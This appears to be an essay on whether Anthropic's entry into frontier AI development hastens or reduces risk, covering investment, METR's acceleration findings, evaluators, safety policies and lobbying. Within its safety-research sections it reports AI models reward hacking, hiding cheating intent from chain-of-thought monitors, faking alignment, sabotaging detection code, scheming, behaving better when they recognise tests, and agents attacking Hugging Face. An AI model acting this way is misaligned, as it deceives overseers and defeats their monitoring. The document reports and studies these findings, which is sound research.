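Anthropic's early money came partly from investors who were worried about AI, including Moskovitz. They were very unlikely to have given the same sums to Google otherwise, so their money probably added to the capital in the race. Amazon, by contrast, was a large cloud company that wanted a stake in AI, and it would presumably have backed another developer if it had not later invested in Anthropic.

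The total amount of capital is not fixed, though. Investors in China held back until ChatGPT showed that language models could make money, and each further commercial success strengthens the case for investing. In May 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. He thought Anthropic was driving an apparent acceleration in frontier companies' combined revenue. If so, Anthropic was not merely taking customers from its rivals. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company's planned initial public offering could be the largest in history. The proceeds from selling shares would let Anthropic buy more computing power.

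A new developer could slow the race or speed it up by changing where talented people work. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they took much of the experience that had produced GPT-3, which may have slowed OpenAI for a time. But a company with a safety mission can recruit people who would not build frontier AI for anyone else. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, still recommends jobs at Anthropic to engineers. Any recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work add to the speed of the race. Some critics think individuals matter a great deal, because a few people pursuing an unpopular idea have often made the breakthroughs, as Radford did with GPT-1.

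Legitimacy is the hardest of these effects to trace. When people who think AI could kill everyone build it themselves, onlookers may conclude that the danger is tolerable, or at least that building AI is respectable. The AI safety movement's public support for Anthropic is easy to document, but nobody has measured whether it led anyone to invest more or regulate less, so any such effect is an inference.

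### Could others take its place?

The case that Anthropic is replaceable looks strong on current benchmark scores. In November 2026, Mowshowitz listed scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Without Anthropic, the best public model would score five points lower but still be very powerful.

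OpenAI is automating its research in much the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete research work that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic thinks a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve nothing wider.

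These figures describe the rivals after years of competing with one another. They can't show what those rivals would have been if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT or if Anthropic had never existed. An early entrant may help create the competitors that later make it replaceable, so replaceability is a better argument against leaving the race now than it was for joining it in 2015 or 2021.

Some critics think there are still few serious developers. One guess is that powerful AI would come five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, since other companies largely follow these three. The example given is OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had experimented with the idea, but the large investments came only after OpenAI showed that it worked. The estimate isn't based on any method, and because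 it assumes all three companies stop together, it can't be used to work out how much any one of them speeds up the race.

Anthropic has also given a reason to doubt that it is fully replaceable. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the company withheld details of what is speeding up its research because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Those details would be of little use to rivals who were about to discover the same methods themselves. McCandlish's view is compatible with the claim that a lone halt achieves nothing if rivals would make the same advances eventually but noticeably later. A halt would then delay those advances, and the dispute is over how long the delay would last and what it would be worth.

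### The acceleration inside Anthropic

McCandlish was responding to an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The assessment is the best evidence so far on how fast a safety-motivated developer is moving. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. It published its findings on 5 November 2026.

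Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement is an index that puts many benchmark scores on one scale. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

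METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the current acceleration. Outsiders have no reliable figures for the compute behind Anthropic's recent models. A speculative estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly on the industry's long-run trend. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Its guess was about 80%, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and it stressed how uncertain that was. Researchers mainly use the models as assistants, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

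Anthropic's other figures on automation are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the company's earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals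 does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The doubling is also less certain than it appeared in the headlines. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a minor news site, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped in assessing premise 4 because it bears on whether safety work is keeping up with the faster progress.

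Outsiders can't see all of the acceleration. Anthropic's published estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and METR got a higher number by including unreleased models. KSL reported that METR also judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Unreleased models can hardly provoke rivals who don't know about them, but they can still shorten the time until Anthropic itself builds something dangerous.

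The findings alarmed several forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects, as his baseline, that humans will lose control of the pace of AI research in 2027, and Christiano wrote of a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks that many people changed their minds too much, in part because they had changed them too little before. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, so the comparison can't show how fast the frontier would be moving without Anthropic.

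### A break-even sum

Simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true for joining to lower the risk. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 15% if a careful developer builds powerful AI first and 30% if anybody else does. These two figures come from an online debate about what a member of Anthropic's staff might believe. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of being first, the risk becomes

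⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × 30% = 25%,

so joining removes 5 percentage points. Now suppose that joining also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and that each month of lost preparation adds 0.5 points of risk. Ten lost months cancel the gain, and joining lowers the risk only if it speeds up arrival by less than that.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the careful developer is first, *R* the risk when others are first, *r* the risk when the careful developer is, and *c* the cost of a lost month, joining pays when the speed-up in months is less than

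*p*(*R* − *r*)/*c*.

| Change to the assumptions | Risk removed before counting lost time | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 10 months |
| Chance of being first is one in two | 7.5 points | 15 months |
| Chance of being first is one in five | 3 points | 6 months |
| Careful developer's risk is 25%, not 15% | 1.7 points | 3.3 months |
| Another equally careful group had a one-in-five chance anyway, and joining raises the total to one in three | 2 points | 4 months |
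| Being first gives only half the benefit, because others build the same thing soon after | 2.5 points | 5 months |
| Its safety research removes another 2 points, whoever is first | 7 points | 14 months |
| A lost month costs 0.25 points | 5 points | 20 months |
| A lost month costs 1 point | 5 points | 5 months |

All these rows assume that a new competitor changes the date but not anyone's precautions. The models of racing give good reason to doubt this. If joining raises the careful developer's own risk to 20% and its rivals' to 33%, the gain shrinks to 1.3 points and the break-even speed-up falls to under three months. If the careful developer stays at 15% but its rivals cut enough corners to reach 37.5%, joining has no benefit, even if it doesn't bring the date forward.

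METR's figures allow a rough guess at how much Anthropic speeds up the race. Suppose that powerful AI is two years away at the old pace, and that the frontier moves at 1.9 times that pace with Anthropic and 1.4 times without it. Powerful AI then arrives in 12.6 months instead of 17.1. This difference of four and a half months subtracts 2.3 points from the original sum, which still favours joining. If powerful AI is four years away at the old pace, the difference is nine months, and the sum barely favours joining. Using 1.4 for a world without Anthropic is questionable, because that figure includes Anthropic's models and reflects rivals that were competing with Anthropic. The gap between the two rates may also be partly an artefact of the benchmarks.

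OpenAI does worse on the same inputs. If the critics are right that it brought ChatGPT forward by a few years, and powerful AI came forward with it, then a three-year speed-up loses 18 points against a gain of 5. But a month lost in 2019 was probably worth less than a month lost now, because few people were using the time to prepare and the large models that some safety research needs did not exist. At 0.1 points a month, the same three years lose only 3.6 points, which is less than the gain. For Anthropic the correction goes the other way. If a month now contains as much progress as two months did before October 2025, losing one may also do twice as much harm. At 1 point a month, the four-and-a-half-month speed-up loses 4.5 points, slightly less than the gain, and the nine-month one loses 9, which is more than the gain.

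## Safety research at the frontier and its adoption by rivals

In the break-even calculation, four extra months of speed-up were offset by safety research that reduced risk by two points regardless of who built powerful AI first. A developer can count that reduction in favour of joining the race only if outsiders could not have done the research and its rivals use the results.

### Findings that needed a developer's training runs

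In 2023, Anthropic argued for working at the frontier mainly because large models behave in ways that small ones don't, so researchers need large ones. Critics replied that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear as models grow, building the next model is itself the danger, and that a careful company would first work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic's researchers also studied some of the most worrying faults, such as deception, by deliberately producing them in weaker models.

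Recent experiments are stronger evidence that safety researchers need access to a developer's training than that they need large models. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A second model read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before answering. The first model sometimes cheated, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and often wrote that it planned to do so. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

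Anthropic researchers reported a related result that November. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks the company had used to train Claude. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

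Both teams had to control the rewards in a developer's own training, which ordinary customers cannot do. An outsider can try something similar on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but cannot check whether the result holds for the training that frontier companies use. Still, neither experiment shows that the researchers needed a new company. Google employs safety researchers too, and the same people might have done similar work there if Google had given them the computing power and let them publish.

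### What outsiders find, and what they miss

The November experiment built on a discovery by outsiders. In February 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's paid interface to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice or praised the enslavement of humans in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers saw a similar, usually weaker, effect in open-weight models. OpenAI later examined GPT-4o's internals, which outsiders could not do, and found patterns that helped explain the behaviour.

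Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, had already shown that an outsider can learn a lot just by talking to models. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal against the wishes of a model's developers or users. According to its *Scheming research*, several of them could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal.

Apollo later negotiated access to OpenAI's training. In September 2025 the two organisations reported that training OpenAI's o3 against scheming had cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The trained model was better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have come from behaving well when it recognised one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes further joint work in which models increasingly favoured what the grader seemed likely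 to reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Apollo needed a frontier developer's cooperation for this research, but did not need to develop frontier models itself.

Without such cooperation, outsiders who want to look inside a model have to use open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That delay is short for most safety research, but if the frontier is now moving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, models improve as much in three months as they once did in six.

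Epoch's estimate also compares only released models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies have stronger ones in-house. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an outsider with open weights is about six months behind the developer's own staff.

Besides missing the newest abilities, outsiders who download a model do not get its training data, the intermediate versions that would show when a fault appeared, or any record of how it behaved inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures,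 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester with only the model cannot examine those procedures.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. If the arrangement works, it would weaken the research case for joining the race, because people could study frontier models and training runs without adding another competitor.

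Outside evaluators gained access to companies' models gradually. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4. METR had informal arrangements with several companies in those years but, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, no formal agreements that guaranteed it access. Its staff worried that people wrongly believed METR officially oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm.

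By early 2026 METR had much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Meta's participation suggests that companies without a safety mission may also let evaluators in, at least once their competitors do. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve METR's June post on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

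On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangements that followed vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Developer | Work and terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
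| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months; studies whether models covertly work against their developers; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned |
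| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site; reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as a way to be accountable without publishing secrets, and lists independence, including holding no shares in the company, among the requirements for evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic then became more open. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the secret. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

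Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

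METR's work at Anthropic this autumn shows how much evaluators can learn from deep access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone using only Anthropic's released models could hardly have made that criticism. That work isn't evidence that Anthropic has kept its September pledge, though, because McCandlish wrote in a public post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that it began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

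Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so they know roughly what is missing. Anthropic says the redacted details could speed up its rivals. If it is right, companies have the best excuse to hide the evidence that is most informative about a dangerous acceleration.

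Evaluators cannot stop a release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* gives the example of OpenAI's Astra. The researchers testing the model found that about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

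Supporters of safety-motivated developers can reply that evaluators have this access only because the companies offered it, and that Anthropic committed to it first. Companies indifferent to safety might have offered much less. Governments could make access compulsory, as Amodei now proposes, and it would then no longer depend on which companies are at the frontier. Until they do, embedded evaluation depends partly on at least one developer being willing to set an example.

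### Safety from second place

A stronger version of the research claim is that a developer must be in the lead to do safety work. Mowshowitz disagreed in October 2026, writing in a heading, "You can do safety from second place." In his later response to Amodei's essay, he pointed out that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a developer can also pursue the race to the top from second place.

The research evidence favours Mowshowitz. OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments required control over the training of capable models, but none of the results depended on those models being the best. In 2023 Anthropic feared being stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", but a developer in second place, three months behind the leader, can still do nearly everything the leader can, a little later.

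Anthropic influenced its rivals even while its models were behind. In September 2023, when Claude 2 still trailed GPT-4, it published its frontier safety policy, the practice that other companies have copied most visibly. This one case can't show how much faster the policy would have spread if Anthropic had been ahead, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies follow only the leader's example.

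A better argument for being first is that if a new danger appears only in the most capable model, the leader will meet it before anyone else and decide how to respond. A careful company in second place might fully understand the danger three months later, but by then the leader may have mishandled it. This argument depends less on research than on the leader's judgement. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs forums for people concerned about AI, objected to this dependence in remarks that Matuschak reproduced in *Anthropic* in 2023. He thought that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders, and that without such trust it was only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

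### How rivals pick up a practice

Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, also asked why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's published safety work. They have an obvious reason when the work improves their products. Anthropic had already argued that methods for making a model behave well often have commercial value, and that showing this may persuade other developers to invest in them. Training models on people's preferences spread through the industry this way.

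A safety method that makes a product slower or less capable has to spread for reasons other than performance. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several independent groups jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought, warning that training could teach models to hide their reasoning. This is a good sign that competitors' researchers read and believe one another's results, but it is unclear whether their employers will give up performance to follow the advice. Rivals can copy a published result regardless of who publishes it, so a frontier developer deserves credit for its spread only if nobody else could have obtained it.

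Recruits can put pressure on companies even where customers don't. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's habit of having recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, but he worries that applicants who want to fit in there may name a practice they know the company values. A rival could then overestimate how much the practice matters to engineers. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Still, a change at a rival is better evidence of a race to the top than what recruits told it.

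Customers probably have a weaker effect, and Amodei claims less about their influence. Buyers can compare prices and performance more easily than they can tell whether a developer tested a model for one month or three. Independent ratings and evaluators' reports could help buyers judge that testing, if enough of them consulted these sources.

Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is a recent test of how fast a rival will follow its example. Altman matched the promise immediately, which fits Amodei's theory. But by the time OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators two months later, it was under other pressures: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessments, and California was suing it over what the state called a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with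 four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example may have affected the timing and wording, but OpenAI would probably have had to let in some outside assessors anyway after that summer.

### From one company's policy to a state law

Frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability, have spread more widely than any other practice that Anthropic helped to start. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and committed the company to pause if its models reached a level before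 the safeguards for it were ready.

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, originated responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic credited it with inspiring its own. The design that later spread came from a group with no frontier model, so it still needed a developer to adopt it. ARC Evals also worked with OpenAI, which might have agreed to go first if Anthropic had not existed, though probably later. Anthropic's contribution at this step was to show that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business.

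The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted from frontier developers and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced in October that it was writing a policy, and it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate a model's risk from low to critical in several areas and release the model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower.

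OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, and in between a government had asked for such policies. OpenAI already employed people who worried about catastrophic risks and had let ARC Evals test GPT-4, so it would probably have written some policy of this kind within a year or two anyway. The close resemblance between the two policies is better evidence of imitation than their timing. Both tie specific safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities, but a company could instead have promised to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety or to submit each model to an outside board.

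Commentators saw at once that the design had a weakness, which rivals also took on when they copied it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that a small team of testers, however skilled, cannot find every capability that the whole internet will find after release. A developer therefore has to set its thresholds well below the level of real danger.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before a second international summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu were among them. None of these three was obviously losing recruits to Anthropic because of its safety policy,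 so the governments that organised the summit probably deserve most of the credit for bringing them in. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the request easier to accept because they were already doing what the commitments required.

Meta published its policy just before the deadline and xAI published a draft, while several other signatories missed the deadline. When METR compared the published policies in 2025, it counted twelve companies. Most of them set thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach those thresholds. The policies differ much more in how precise the thresholds are and in what the company must do if its safeguards are not ready.

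In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the bill. These companies had already written frameworks, so it was hard for opponents to argue that writing one was impossible. But lawmakers also had other reasons to act. The European Union was drafting its AI Act before Anthropic published anything on the subject, and the Act later required risk assessments for the most capable general-purpose models. Some legal duty to assess catastrophic risks seems likely even without Anthropic, though a law in the particular form of SB 53 seems less likely.

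Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his view, this shows that a developer can give the state one document and use another for its real decisions. A company can therefore comply with the law and still weaken its voluntary commitments, which the law does not automatically make binding.

Together, the steps support a modest version of the race to the top. Anthropic's example probably led to earlier frontier safety policies and influenced their design, while governments were mainly responsible for extending them to reluctant companies.

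### Ratings, and imitation in the other direction

A published policy may have little effect on what a company does. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks independent experts to grade developers' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies about a D. No company received more than a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival.

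The scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had moved closer to Anthropic's, as expected in a race to the top, but the Future of Life Institute changed some of its criteria between editions, so these small differences may mean little. The gap between the top three and the rest is much larger. Meta and xAI had published safety policies and still scored poorly, which suggests that companies adopt such policies more readily than the work behind them. The graders also rely partly on what companies choose to tell them. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported that American and British government institutes and three independent groups had tested o3 before its release. This answer shows that tests took place, but not how much the testers could see or whether OpenAI would have acted on a bad result.

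Companies can also copy one another's lower standards, and some have policies that allow it. 80,000 Hours describes a clause OpenAI added in 2025 that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic included a similar provision in its October 2024 policy, and in 2026 it rewrote the policy so that its promise to pause also depended on its position relative to competitors.

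Such clauses are sensible in one respect, because refusing to help with a biological weapon prevents very little harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. But a single careless release could then lower the standard for every company with such a clause, while a careful release raises it only for companies that choose to follow. The reasoning also does not apply to the danger of losing control of a model, because a developer that relaxes its controls in response to a rival's poorly controlled AI adds a second danger to the first.

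## Influence on governments

A law can stop one careless company from lowering the standard for the others, which no company can do by example alone. Amodei argued in his November 2026 essay that even if most frontier companies operated safely, the defection of one would put the public at risk (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A developer that helped bring about a good law could therefore reduce risks that its own precautions don't address. According to Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Anthropic has argued for years that leading in AI lets it take part in policy discussions in Washington and push for policies that match the danger.

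### Why officials might listen to a developer

Officials need to know what the newest models can do, and developers find out first. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, officials could learn how good the models were at cyberattacks only from Anthropic or from people it had given access. Governments also tend to consult the companies they plan to regulate, because those companies know which rules are practical and will have to follow them.

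A developer's economic importance also helps it influence governments. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and few politicians can ignore a company of that size. Lawfare observes that Amodei's views on AI policy carry significant weight and connects this with his senior posts at leading AI firms.

Reckless developers have most of these advantages too, but a safety-motivated developer can also testify against its own interest. When business groups claim that a rule would cripple the industry, a professor can deny it, but a developer that denies it has a product at stake and would have to obey the rule itself.

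### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders test their models before release, protect them from theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. The testing promise applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available.

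The companies were invited because they had frontier models, since only a company with a model can promise to test it. Their position at the frontier does less to explain what they promised. The Biden administration wanted quick results without waiting for Congress, and it obtained the same promises from Amazon and Meta as from the companies that had warned that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2023, President Biden went further and ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so any influence the companies had on it lasted about fifteen months.

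### Two California bills and a ban on state laws

California offers better evidence of influence, because legislators there changed a bill while a developer was lobbying them. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols. Anthropic at first asked for changes. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Wiener revised the bill based partly on Anthropic's input and dropped a planned government committee to oversee AI.

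Amodei then wrote a cautiously favourable letter. He liked the duty to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, because some companies had no such protocols. He still disliked enforcement before any harm had occurred. THE Journal reported his warning that the attorney general could still seek court orders against a developer in advance, which he called "a vector for overreach".

Anthropic asked for changes that mostly weakened the bill, and it got many of them. Its position at the frontier helped it shape the text, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the revised version, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's defenders can argue that the bill would have had even less chance of becoming law without those changes.

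In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin makes it hard to give one executive much credit, especially as governors and child-safety groups had also objected.

Anthropic's support for SB 53, Wiener's next bill, is the strongest support for the argument that safety-minded developers can influence governments by joining the race. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, which big business and technology groups opposed. The bill required companies to have safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protected whistleblowers.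 KQED thought the endorsement might help convince Newsom to sign it.

But Newsom had set up a working group after his veto, and Wiener said he had written SB 53 to match its findings, so the bill already suited the governor before Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and that other parties were the obstacle. If so, Anthropic's support made a modest law somewhat more likely to pass but was not enough to produce the stronger one it wanted.

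### Out of favour in Washington

Anthropic had much less success with the Trump administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suited it. Amodei responded with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), in which he strongly agreed with recent remarks by Vice President JD Vance on AI and pointed out that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Nextgov covered the response in *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* called it grovelling. Amodei's statement is some evidence that a company softens its tone to stay in favour, though he did not withdraw his support for regulation.

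The dispute with the US defence department in February 2026 is strong evidence in the other direction. The department wanted to be free to use Claude in ways that Anthropic would not accept, and the two fought over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic held to its limits, and the department blacklisted it. Only a company with a model the military wanted could have had this argument. But the department could buy from other developers. Axios reports that months later a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, was still calling Anthropic the AI company most hostile to the warfighter. Anthropic kept control over its own product but did not change what the government wanted to do with AI.

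Things got worse in June, when the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models and the company disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world at the time and was the most valuable startup, but its influence had weakened as its capability grew, at least with this administration.

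In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Anthropic joined them as a company. The signatories had authority because they built the technology. Many of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so such a letter did not depend on there being a safety-motivated developer. Amodei's September essay took its name and much of its vocabulary from the letter. The letter had less effect on the president, who dismissed calls to slow down as coming from "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

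Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks before the signing.

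That timing suggests his proposal had some influence. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, an election was five weeks away, and a voluntary agreement let the president act without accepting the regulation he disliked. Meta and xAI also signed, despite their poor safety grades, and so did Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Companies were probably invited more for their size than for a reputation for caution. Like the commitments of 2023, the Accord has no legal force.

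### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is the best evidence of what the company asks lawmakers for. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

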